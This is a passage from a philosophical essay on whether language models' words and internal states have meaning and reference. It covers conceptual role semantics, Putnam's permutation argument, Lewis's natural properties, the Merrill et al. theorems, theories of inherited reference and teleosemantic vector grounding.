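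Piantadosi and Hill's last comparison is with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often correctly arranges parts of a protein around where a zinc ion would sit. Like the reconstruction from a single quantity, this makes it risky to judge what a network can learn by looking only at its training data. Piantadosi and Hill treat whether language models have learned conceptual roles as an empirical question. They think the answer is a promising but partial yes, because the models succeed on tasks that require relating concepts and their internal geometry has measured similarities to human judgements.

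They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. "Water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery made the concept richer. They expect cameras and bodies to enrich a model's concepts in the same way. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, agrees that there is more to meaning than reference. He thinks language models have decent *functional* grounding, meaning grounding in the roles their states play, but weak social grounding and only indirect causal grounding.

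The postage stamp example supports a weaker conclusion than Piantadosi and Hill want. It shows that nobody learns the word "stamp" just by memorising what stamps look like. But the word still refers to stamps, and would refer to glass ones too if a country issued them. The role helps to settle which things count as stamps, but it does not remove the need for a relation to those things.

### Holism, correlation and the missing senses

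Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. If every inference is part of a word's role, they mean different things by "tiger", so they aren't disagreeing. Each person would also mean something new by the word whenever she learned anything about tigers. Philosophers call this consequence *holism*.

A defender could count only some inferences toward a concept's meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male", which seems to hold because of what the words mean. But Quine challenged the idea that such inferences can be separated from ordinary beliefs. Block adds that if only such inferences count, "cat" may end up meaning the same as "dog". He would rather give up strict sameness of meaning and speak of degrees of similarity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this proposal. To measure how similar a concept's role is for two people,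 one would have to count the inferences they share, but two inferences are the same only if they involve the same concepts.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related difficulty about how meanings combine. Someone who thinks snakes are especially dangerous when they rattle will infer danger from "This is a rattling snake", but might not infer it from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake" alone. The phrase's role therefore seems to include more than the roles of its parts. Block replies that this argument assumes every inference is part of the role.

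These are real problems for the theory, but they are no worse for a language model than for a person who reads a newspaper. Millière and Buckner raise a problem that seems more specific to models. A model trained to predict the next token learns which words tend to occur together, but it is unclear whether these correlations amount to inferential roles or only resemble them. For example, "salt" often appears near "pepper", but "Pass the salt" implies nothing about pepper.

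Block's own account suggests how to tell a conditional from a mere association. Suppose a system contains the sentence "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" and treats it as a conditional. Adding "Felix is a cat" should then make the system tend to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" should make it tend to produce "Felix is not a cat". If asked whether Felix is an animal, it should look for evidence that he is a cat. A mere association between "cat" and "animal" would not produce this whole pattern.

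Researchers can test a trained model for such patterns, and how it was trained doesn't settle the outcome. Søgaard thinks it would be odd to deny that language models have such relations, since they do very well on tests of entailment and synonymy and are too small to have memorised everything they read. That seems right if a role consists in what a system is disposed to do.

Some philosophers, including Brandom, think that a concept's role consists of the inferences one *ought* to make. Block reports an example of Kripke's that shows why this matters, in which a man says that 57 + 65 = 5. He may have made a mistake, or he may mean by "+" an odd operation that gives 5 here but otherwise matches addition. If he would give the same answers either way, we can't tell which from his dispositions. If this shows that a model has no real concept of addition, it may also show that the man has none.

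Block's original theory also requires a concept to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs. Millière and Buckner point out that a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Even if its tokens count as inputs and outputs, as a defender might say, the role that "red" plays in the model lacks everything that connects a person's concept of red with the look of red things.

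A person who lacks a sense can still share concepts with people who have it. Fodor had asked how conceptual role semantics could allow that Block and an imaginary "Blind Me" share the concept of water, when their evidence about water differs so much. Block answered that the concept's roles in the two might still be alike if described abstractly enough, but agreed that what they mainly share is probably reference to the same stuff. So the blind man shares the concept mainly because of reference, which Piantadosi and Hill want to make optional.

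### What picks out the things the relations are about

Fodor mocked an early computer-based version of the theory by supposing that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" was an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a book in the New York Public Library. In that case, he said, the question wouldn't even be about Napoleon. Fred Dretske compared the theory to trying to make ice cream without cream by turning the crank faster. Block could agree with both, because his second factor relates internal states to the world. Their complaint applies to the view that internal relations are enough by themselves.

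The mathematician Max Newman had made this complaint precise in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related. Newman pointed out that such knowledge would be almost empty. In logic, a relation can be any set of pairs. Given enough things, one can always choose pairs that form the required pattern, so if we know only that *some* relation among them has this pattern, we know little more than how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter, and explained that he had always assumed some connection in space and time between perceptions and the things beyond them.

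A small example shows how much depends on this concession. Four villages, Ashby, Belton, Carlton and Denton, lie along a straight road at 0, 1, 4 and 6 miles. A language model has a vector for each name, and the four vectors happen to lie on a line with the same spacing. The model can't use the spelling of the names. How many of the 24 possible pairings of words with villages fit?

Suppose someone has already settled that distance between vectors stands for distance along the road. The six distances between pairs of villages are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 miles. The words "Ashby" and "Denton" are farthest apart, so they must go with the two villages at the ends. "Belton" is one unit from "Ashby", and Ashby is the only end village with a neighbour one mile away, so "Ashby" must go with Ashby and "Belton" with that neighbour. That leaves one village for each of the other two words, so only one pairing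 fits.

If the four villages stood at the corners of a square, and the vectors did too, eight pairings of words with villages would fit. "Ashby" could go with any of the four corners. The word diagonally opposite it would then have to go with the opposite corner, and the other two words could go either way round, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. Real landscapes are seldom so symmetrical, and a defender can reasonably expect more text to add enough detail to leave only one pairing.

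But so far someone has settled in advance that the vectors stand for road distances. Suppose nobody has, and the villages also differ in height above a river:

| Village | Miles along the road | Metres above the river | Word that fits by road | Word that fits by height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0 | 40 | "Ashby" | "Carlton" |
| Belton | 1 | 60 | "Belton" | "Denton" |
| Carlton | 4 | 0 | "Carlton" | "Ashby" |
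| Denton | 6 | 10 | "Denton" | "Belton" |

The heights, in order, are 0, 10, 40 and 60 metres, which is the same pattern. Measured by height, the word "Ashby" fits Carlton as perfectly as it fits Ashby measured by road distance. The vectors are the same in both cases, so they can't show which comparison is right.

If any relation may count, every pairing of the words with the villages fits. Suppose we pair them at random and define the "span" between two villages as the distance between the vectors of the words paired with them. The spans then match the distances perfectly, because we defined them that way. This works for all 24 pairings, and it would also work with any other four objects in place of the villages.

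Adding structure can reduce eight pairings to one, but all 24 remain possible while the choice of relation is open. Structure can select an interpretation only after something else has determined which relation in the world the structure is supposed to match. The obvious candidate here is the history of the vectors, if people who had travelled the road wrote about its length in miles, but that history isn't one of the relations among the vectors.

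### Putnam's cherries and Lewis's natural properties

A text-trained model would also have the words "mile", "road" and "height". Putnam argued that a sentence such as "Belton is a mile from Ashby by road" wouldn't settle the matter, because one can reinterpret those words as well.

His argument starts with any *permutation* $\pi$, a way of swapping objects around that puts $\pi(x)$ in the place of each object $x$. He then reinterprets the whole language at once, so that a name that referred to $x$ refers instead to $\pi(x)$, and a predicate that was true of $x$ is true instead of $\pi(x)$. If the permutation swaps Ashby and Denton, the name "Ashby" now refers to Denton. But "lies at the start of the road" is now true of Denton and not of Ashby, so "Ashby lies at the start of the road" is still true. The same goes for relational predicates such as "is a mile from". Every sentence keeps its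 truth value, and since nothing inside the speaker has changed, every word keeps its internal role.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gave a version that works in every possible situation, not just the actual one. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" by cases. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words apply as usual. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and the sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before, although in the actual world it is about cherries.

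One might object that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that "cause" is one more word in the theory and can be reinterpreted too.

The American philosopher David Lewis rejected this answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that if causation fixes reference, then words must actually stand in causal relations to things, whatever anyone means by "causation". It isn't enough for the sentence "Causation fixes reference" to be true on some interpretation.

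Lewis proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others. Things with the same electric charge really are alike, and cats are much more alike than the things Putnam's reinterpreted "cat" applies to, which are cherries in some situations and cats in others, depending on what is on what. Lewis held that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. An interpretation that uses road distance is therefore better than one that uses spans.

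This rules out most of the 24 pairings, but not the one that uses height, which is as natural a quantity as distance along a road. Lewis could reply that an interpretation has to make sense of everything the speakers say, and that perhaps only one does so without using unnatural properties somewhere. This may be true for a language as rich as English. But it does not support the view that internal relations are enough, because Lewis makes reference determinate by appealing to which properties are natural, and that is a fact about the world outside the speaker's head.

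Putnam's reinterpretations don't change "and", "not" or "if", so his argument is compatible with the view that internal roles fix what these words mean. It also fits Block's theory well. Fodor and Lepore asked Block what would stop a sentence with the role of "Water is greenish" from being true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied that nothing in his theory was meant to stop it, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the same question.

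### What Merrill and colleagues proved

In related work, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect reasoner with unlimited data could learn about what expressions in computer programs mean from tests stating that two expressions have the same value. Programmers often write such tests, and someone who read enough of them might be able to work out what the expressions mean.

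They gave the learner more help than text would. It can ask an *oracle* whether any two expressions have the same value in any *context*, meaning the program text around them, and the oracle answers truthfully. From a finite number of answers, the learner must build an internal representation of each expression. A separate procedure that can't consult the oracle then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions are equal in a given context. The learner *emulates* the language if these decisions are always right.

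Their first theorem shows that every *strongly transparent* language can be emulated. In such a language, an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as "2+2", and stops at the first that does. It then represents "2+2" by that string's position in the list. Since "4" and "1+3" lead to the same position, comparing positions shows that all three are equal.

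But this position isn't the number four. If every expression for four stood for nine, and every expression for nine stood for four, the oracle would give exactly the same answers. So even where the theorem guarantees success, the learner finds out only which expressions have the same value, as Newman would have expected.

The second theorem concerns languages in which a name can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of such languages that no learner can emulate. Each language contains programs that check whether some number $n$ is less than a fixed number $M$. The languages differ only in $M$, which may be any natural number or infinity, and the learner isn't told its value.

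If $M$ is infinite, the check always gives the value "true". The learner asks about finitely many values of $n$, the largest of which is $n_q$, and the oracle answers each time that the check has the same value as "true". But the language in which $M = n_q + 1$ would have produced the same answers, so the learner would have built the same representations for it. In that language the check is false for every $n$ greater than $n_q$, so the same representations would have to give "true" for one language and "false" for the other, which is impossible.

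This is a valid proof of a narrow result. The learner succeeds only if it is never wrong about any $n$, however large. As Merrill and colleagues note, if $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of a million. The difficulty also has little to do with grounding, because a learner that could run the programs and watch what they printed would still see only finitely many results, and couldn't tell an infinite $M$ from a very large one.

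The theorems also assume that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. English doesn't meet this assumption, since what "that dog" refers to depends on which dog is there. Merrill and colleagues expect such features to make meaning harder to learn, but say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They add that if meaning consists in which objects or situations expressions pick out, an ungrounded system can't understand it "in a direct sense". This claim follows from that definition of meaning, and neither theorem establishes it.

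### Giving up reference

A defender of conceptual roles might accept all of this and try to do without reference. Piantadosi and Hill's examples seem to support this, but they show only that a word can be meaningful without a referent in a language where many other words refer. They don't show that a whole language could work that way. "Justice" names nothing one could point at, but the judgement that a certain verdict was unjust is about that verdict, and depends on what the court did. The sentence about the king of San Francisco is about a real city and a real part of it. The example of the tiny accordion relies on reference to aphids and accordions.

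If no word referred to anything, "Lagos is bigger than Lisbon" wouldn't be about two cities, and nothing would make it true or false. It would still follow from "Lisbon is smaller than Lagos", and one could call its role among such sentences its meaning. Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that if one takes away meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Block thought the dispute was only about words. He was willing to call such a role a *determinant* of meaning, since he claimed only that a full theory of meaning would need it.

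A defender of language models could fall back on the same position. She could still explain why a model reasons sensibly about stamps and tigers, but she could no longer say that what it writes is true. Piantadosi and Hill don't want to concede this much. They write that having the right relationships among concepts "allows you to determine the reference". The example of the villages shows that this holds only if something has already settled what the relationships are to be compared with. Piantadosi and Hill would do better to follow Block and let something outside the internal roles supply the reference.

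McDowell would regard meaning without reference as still a self-contained game, because no fact about Lagos could then make "Lagos is bigger than Lisbon" mistaken. He could accept words like "justice", because he requires judgements to answer to the world, not every word to stand for something visible. Harman's long-arm roles would satisfy him only if the world gives the thinker reasons. If red things merely cause people to say "red", he would object as he did to Brandom.

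Lewis's natural properties would not satisfy McDowell either. If they settled that a model's vectors are about road distances, the vectors would have that subject matter because of how the world divides up, even though no road had ever given the model a reason for anything. The model would be like Davidson's brain in a vat, whose thoughts have objects that only an outside interpreter can identify.

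Newman and Putnam support part of McDowell's case by giving a reason, independent of his theory of experience, to think that judgements connected only with one another would not be about anything in particular. But in the example of the villages, anything that picked out the right relation would be enough. A causal history might do that, and neither argument shows that only a reason could.

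## The view that language models inherit reference from human speakers

In the example of the four villages, a model's vectors fitted the places in more than one way, and the history of the words could have settled which way was right. Saul Kripke showed in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) how history might settle what a name refers to, and Hilary Putnam did much the same for words like "water" and "elm". Both were writing about people, but several philosophers now apply their ideas to language models and conclude that a model's words refer to what ours do because it got them from us.

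### How a name reaches its bearer

Before Kripke, many philosophers thought that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler 2025) describes Searle's version, in which "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a weighted list of descriptions, such as "taught Alexander" and "came from Stagira".

Kripke argued that speakers can refer to someone even if they know too little to single that person out. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator. That description fits many other men, yet when these people say "Cicero" they are talking about Cicero. Speakers can also refer to someone when what they believe about that person is false. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about whoever did invent it.

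Kripke proposed instead that names refer through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker who uses the name refers to the person the parents named, even if she has forgotten where she heard it. Kripke offered this as a picture, not a complete theory, and he knew of exceptions. The name "Santa Claus" traces back to a saint, but a child who uses it isn't talking about the saint.

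Putnam used the example of elms and beeches. Suppose a woman can't tell them apart and believes exactly the same things about both. If she points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. A few people can tell the trees apart, and everyone else relies on them without needing to know how they do it.

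### Luke, the ants and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a picnic at which ants happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. He first heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article that made this claim. The article was wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

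Luke's message is a false claim about Peano. If descriptions determined what names refer to, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. This is because the only interesting thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. The ants' trail isn't about Peano or Gödel, though someone could read it as if it were.

Suppose that a language model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. It has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, but the same is true of Luke. So if the model fails to refer to Peano, there must be another reason. Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano, so for them the model's case depends on whether it belongs to that community too.

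They use this to answer the argument that a model can't get reference from form alone. They agree that the shapes and order of words don't determine what the words refer to. But the words in the training data also have histories, which can determine their reference whether or not the model has access to those histories.

Mandelkern and Linzen point out that models hold linguistically ordinary conversations, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have shown that models belong to the community. Membership may also require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That doesn't seem to be a great obstacle, because language models are good at learning connections between words.

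Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has referred to Peano. If he has, Harnad is wrong to require that words rest on sensory contact with the things they name. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we may credit him with reference partly because we assume that he has a mind. His case shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but leaves open whether a system without wants or beliefs could refer.

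### Intending to use a name as others do

Kripke added the condition that whoever receives a name must *intend* to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. She got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but she uses it to mean the aardvark. If a language model can't intend anything, it can't meet the condition either.

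Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he still refers to Peano. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with the community's use, which a small child has without knowing what a speech community is. They leave open whether a model could have even this implicit intention. Gary Ostertag has argued that it couldn't, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, count him among those who deny that a model's text has any meaning.

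In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and argues that the names they use and many of their words for kinds of things still refer. He thinks people need to intend to use a name as it was used when they learned it, because something has to keep their later uses in line with those earlier ones. In a language model, training does this. The model's design makes it use words as its training texts used them, so it doesn't need the intention as well.

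Wheeler objects that Koch has misdescribed the training, and that texts serve only as data about which words follow which. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in some philosophy books, where the count would be the same whether or not Kant had meant anything by his sentences. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a count of "and" leaves out nearly everything about how the books use their words, whereas a trained model ends up using "Einstein" very much as its sources did. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak evidence about what it takes for a name to refer.

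Wheeler still thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences. A thermostat's display can state the temperature correctly although the thermostat intends nothing. In his example, Wheeler and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an email account. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to whichever of them filled in the bank's form, even if nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

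Lederman and Mahowald doubt that designers' intentions can determine whether a model's words mean anything. Suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. Koch can avoid this objection if by "design" he means what the training does, whatever the builders wanted. But then he comes close to saying that the right kind of causal connection is enough for reference.

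According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp gives up the intention requirement in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) and holds that a speaker can borrow a name's reference by mechanically repeating it. She points to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and to children, who use names competently at an early age. She then needs another explanation of why the aardvark owner's "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. One is that the owner has given the name to her aardvark. This doesn't require us to suppose that every other speaker intends to preserve the old reference.

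Millière and Buckner also report that Emma Borg reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She says that a model's output has the content of a sentence type, rather than what a particular person means by the sentence on a particular occasion, and that it gets this content through deference to the linguistic community. Borg denies that models have the original intentionality that agency and conscious understanding require. On her view, then, a model depends on other people for what its words refer to, as Putnam's woman does, but unlike her it has no thoughts of its own.

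In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls Koch's reliance on a causal theory of reference needlessly controversial and suggests starting instead from J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch has defended his approach in reply. Green is right that anyone who rejects Kripke's account of names will also reject Koch's argument, but they would still have to explain how Luke can be wrong about Peano.

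### Copies, new sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald give the most detailed account of how meaning might pass through a machine that has no intentions. They call it *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are technologies for passing on text, like libraries and printing presses.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words refer to Shakespeare, and so do the words in every printed copy of her book. Even a copy made by accident, when a loose page blows into a running photocopier, refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's words have *basic* meaning and that the words on the copies have *derivative* meaning, which requires only the right causal connection with an original.

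Much of what a language model writes is new, not copied. To see whether new text could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald first consider a machine that copies single words at random from a pile of text. Each word is a copy and so refers. But if the machine prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have come together by accident, so Lederman and Mahowald judge that the line as a whole means nothing.

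A second machine takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with another name from the data. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something, even though perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The difference is that the second machine reliably keeps the structure of the sentence it started from. Grammatical structure alone wouldn't be enough to give a language model's sentences meaning, because some grammatical sentences are nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's sentences have derivative meaning because the model is causally sensitive to whether its data are *intelligible*. It writes intelligible sentences because it was trained on them, and would write gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

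New names pose a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the model had no chain of communication to join. In a second version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then talks about them, so the things named are new as well as the names.

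A human intention elsewhere in the process might make the name refer. The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might have supplied it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a base model could do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer. The person who typed the request may have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever the facts fit, but the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a program had generated the same request at random. Lederman and Mahowald find it more promising to say that the reader makes the name refer, although on that view it is hard to see why the same words would mean nothing if the wind had formed them in sand.

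Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the model itself has intentions. According to *interpretationism*, which Davidson held in one form, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If we suppose that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about her. They conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have intentions. Pepp suggests that a model processing its own text might exercise a primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, which is less than a full intention.

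Bibliotechnists can say more about the Robespierre example than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Kripke accepted that people can introduce a name by description, as detectives might call an unknown murderer "Jack". The descriptions of Marion Starlight contain inherited words such as "Committee of Public Safety", which together could pick out one man and so give the new name its reference. But the detectives also decide to use "Jack" for whoever fits the description, and a photocopier does nothing comparable. The new names therefore remain a problem for anyone who thinks that models only pass on text.

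### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, don't think models pass on meaning at all. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone who hears her thinks she means that. On the hearers' interpretation, her remark would be true, but most people will judge that it was false, because she meant the animal. So neither her words alone nor their most natural interpretation determines what she said.

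Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many languages, so something must connect a speaker's use of the marks with one set of conventions, as when an English visitor says "boot" and means part of a car. They think people make this connection through implicit intentions and beliefs about what words mean. A language model has neither, because it processes numbered tokens, which often aren't even whole words, and it learns in training only which tokens tend to follow which. Its sentences seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. Hattangadi and Schoubye call what readers supply *ersatz* meaning, and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

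Part of their argument rests on the claim that "bat" has the same vector in a model whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true only of the vector a token starts with, before the network's layers adjust it to the context. "Bat" ends up with a different vector after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket. This doesn't prove that the model means the animal, but the model may well contain the information they say it lacks.

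They make a related objection about names. There are millions of people called Muhammad, and if the boxer is the main source of the name in the training data, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. Wheeler's bank answers this. "Samuel" refers to the man who filled in the form, because the name reached the message from his form and not from every Samuel the programmers had heard of. Likewise, a customer's name reaches the model's reply from his own record, and that record belongs to the name's history as much as the training data do. (This helps less with "boot" when nothing in the conversation indicates which country's English is in use. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, and that its reference may be indeterminate as a result.)

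Hattangadi and Schoubye also apply Lederman and Mahowald's own test to the claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. A community might speak English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. Hattangadi and Schoubye infer that the model is sensitive to statistics and not to meaning.

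But the same is true of a photocopier. It responds only to patterns of ink, and would make the same marks from a book in English* as from a book in English. Hattangadi and Schoubye nevertheless agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means. A copy made in the English* community would mean what the book's author meant. Someone who believes in inherited reference can likewise say that a model trained there would produce sentences of English*. Putnam's Twin Earth story leads us to expect this.

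A stronger objection is that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copier leaves the text mostly intact. If someone copied *Silent Spring* so carelessly that hardly a sentence survived, the result would no longer mean what Carson meant. A language model breaks up its texts far more thoroughly. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that the model recombines words in ways that depend on how people combine them, but they give no exact account of intelligibility, so it is hard to say how much a text can be rearranged before it loses its derivative meaning.

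The ersatz view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a model writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, and a reader takes this to be about cricket equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye say that, strictly speaking, he hasn't misunderstood it, because there was nothing to understand. Most people would say he has, and the history of the words explains why.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé agree with the defenders of inheritance about where a model's apparent meaning comes from. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they write that people have already connected the words in the training texts with the world, by seeing snow, gripping cups and answering for what they say. A model uses these connections, but Floridi and his colleagues add that "inheritance is not possession". Because the model makes no connections of its own, it avoids Harnad's problem without solving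 it.

They describe a model as confined to quotation. Alice can use the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to make a claim about Paris, and she is responsible for that claim and may have to defend it. They say a model learns only that people write this sentence in certain contexts, and produces it in similar ones. The user then interprets the output as a claim about a city.

Their definition of a hallucination, a made-up answer, follows the same idea. Let $P_{\text{human}}$ be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources to answer a question, and $P_{\text{AI}}$ the set of claims that a user finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if $P_{\text{AI}} \subseteq P_{\text{human}}$, meaning that it contains only claims the person could have drawn from those sources. If a model is asked what photosynthesis needs and answers "light and carbon dioxide",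 its answer is sound, although it leaves out water. If it adds "soil", it is hallucinating. Soundness is judged against what people have written in reliable sources, so a sound answer can be false if those sources are wrong.

Much of this is compatible with what Mandelkern and Linzen say. They ask whether a model's *words* refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé deny that the model makes claims, but accept that any reference its outputs have comes through human text. They disagree with the defenders of inheritance only in holding that the user gives the output its meaning. Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in a file that nobody ever opens. On their account, the sentence has no meaning until someone interprets it, whereas if reference depends on the history of words, it is already false. The second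 answer seems better, because we would say that a wrong date of birth in a photocopied biography is false even if nobody reads the copy.

Most people who talk about Andromeda also borrow their reference from other speakers, so borrowing alone doesn't make a model different from them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé make a better point when they argue that a model, unlike a person, can't stand behind what it says because it has no commitments to defend.

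### What inheritance gives

If a photocopier's copies refer to Shakespeare, then producing words that refer requires no understanding, as Lederman and Mahowald say. The photocopier has no concept of Shakespeare and makes no judgements about him. So even if a language model's words inherit reference from human speakers, the model may have no concepts and make no judgements.

Luke inherits only the reference of a name. He already knows what a person is and roughly what it is to prove something, and he believes the article when he reads it. Kripke's and Putnam's examples all involve people like him, who have plenty of thoughts of their own and depend on others for what a few of their words refer to. Philosophers who apply these examples to a language model must suppose that a system could inherit the reference of every word it has. The examples neither rule this out nor support it.

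The case that a model has concepts is stronger if inheritance is combined with conceptual roles. The history of words could supply the relation to outside things that Block left to some other theory. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that even the word "and" needs more than its role, because an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without joining any sentences. That objection no longer holds if the other words in a model's sentences already refer to things. A model that reasons well about elms, using a word whose history goes back to elms, has a much better claim to the concept than a photocopier does.

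Inheritance is a fairly direct answer to Bender and Koller, because the words in a training text are linked to things outside language whether or not the learner can find the link. When their octopus sends the word "bear" down the cable, the word refers to bears. The answer is incomplete because Bender and Koller asked whether a system could *learn* meanings from form, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words refer. The octopus still can't advise anyone on how to fight a bear, but its ignorance doesn't show that its messages are about nothing.

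McDowell's worry is harder to answer by appeal to inheritance. Inheritance works well against Bender and Koller because a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the speaker doesn't know that history. But for McDowell, a fact can't be a thinker's reason for anything unless it is available to her. A chain of causes connects a model with Peano, but what Peano proved or failed to prove never becomes a reason for the model to write one thing rather than another.

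Whether a sentence is about the world is a separate question from whether the system that produced it has made a judgement. If a chess player writes the wrong square on her scoresheet, the entry is false, and so is the same entry on a photocopy. What happened on the board makes both entries false, but the photocopier hasn't judged anything. A model's sentences could likewise be false because of what happened in the world without being the model's judgements.

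McDowell can agree that Luke refers to Peano. Luke's message expresses a judgement because he can have reasons for and against it. If his teacher tells him that Gödel, not Peano, proved the theorem, Luke has a reason to change his mind. The history of the name "Peano" explains whom he was wrong about, but not what enables him to recognise his mistake.

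## The view that training gives internal states the function of representing the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version came out in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can make some of a language model's internal states represent things outside language, whether or not anybody interprets them. Such states would have original meaning. A photocopier has no such states, even though a scoresheet it copies can be false about a chess game. Their argument rests on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state represents what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about.

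### Which kind of grounding matters

Harnad's problem concerned symbols, but a language model computes with vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask whether a model's vectors are ever about dogs or rainstorms. They find that people use "grounding" for five different things:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation with what it represents, such as the word "dog" with dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it with sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a stored image of a dog.
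- *Relational grounding* connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers achieve when they make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog".
- *Epistemic grounding* connects it with a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding would solve the problem. The other four kinds of grounding link one representation to another, which leaves open what the second one is about. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may be just their role in inference. They think Harnad's own solution fails for this reason, because linking the word "horse" to an inner copy of a horse's shape doesn't explain what makes the copy represent horses. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who said that a causal connection through the senses links the copy to the horse.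 Their real disagreement with him is about whether the connection has to run through the system's own senses.

### The frog and the bee

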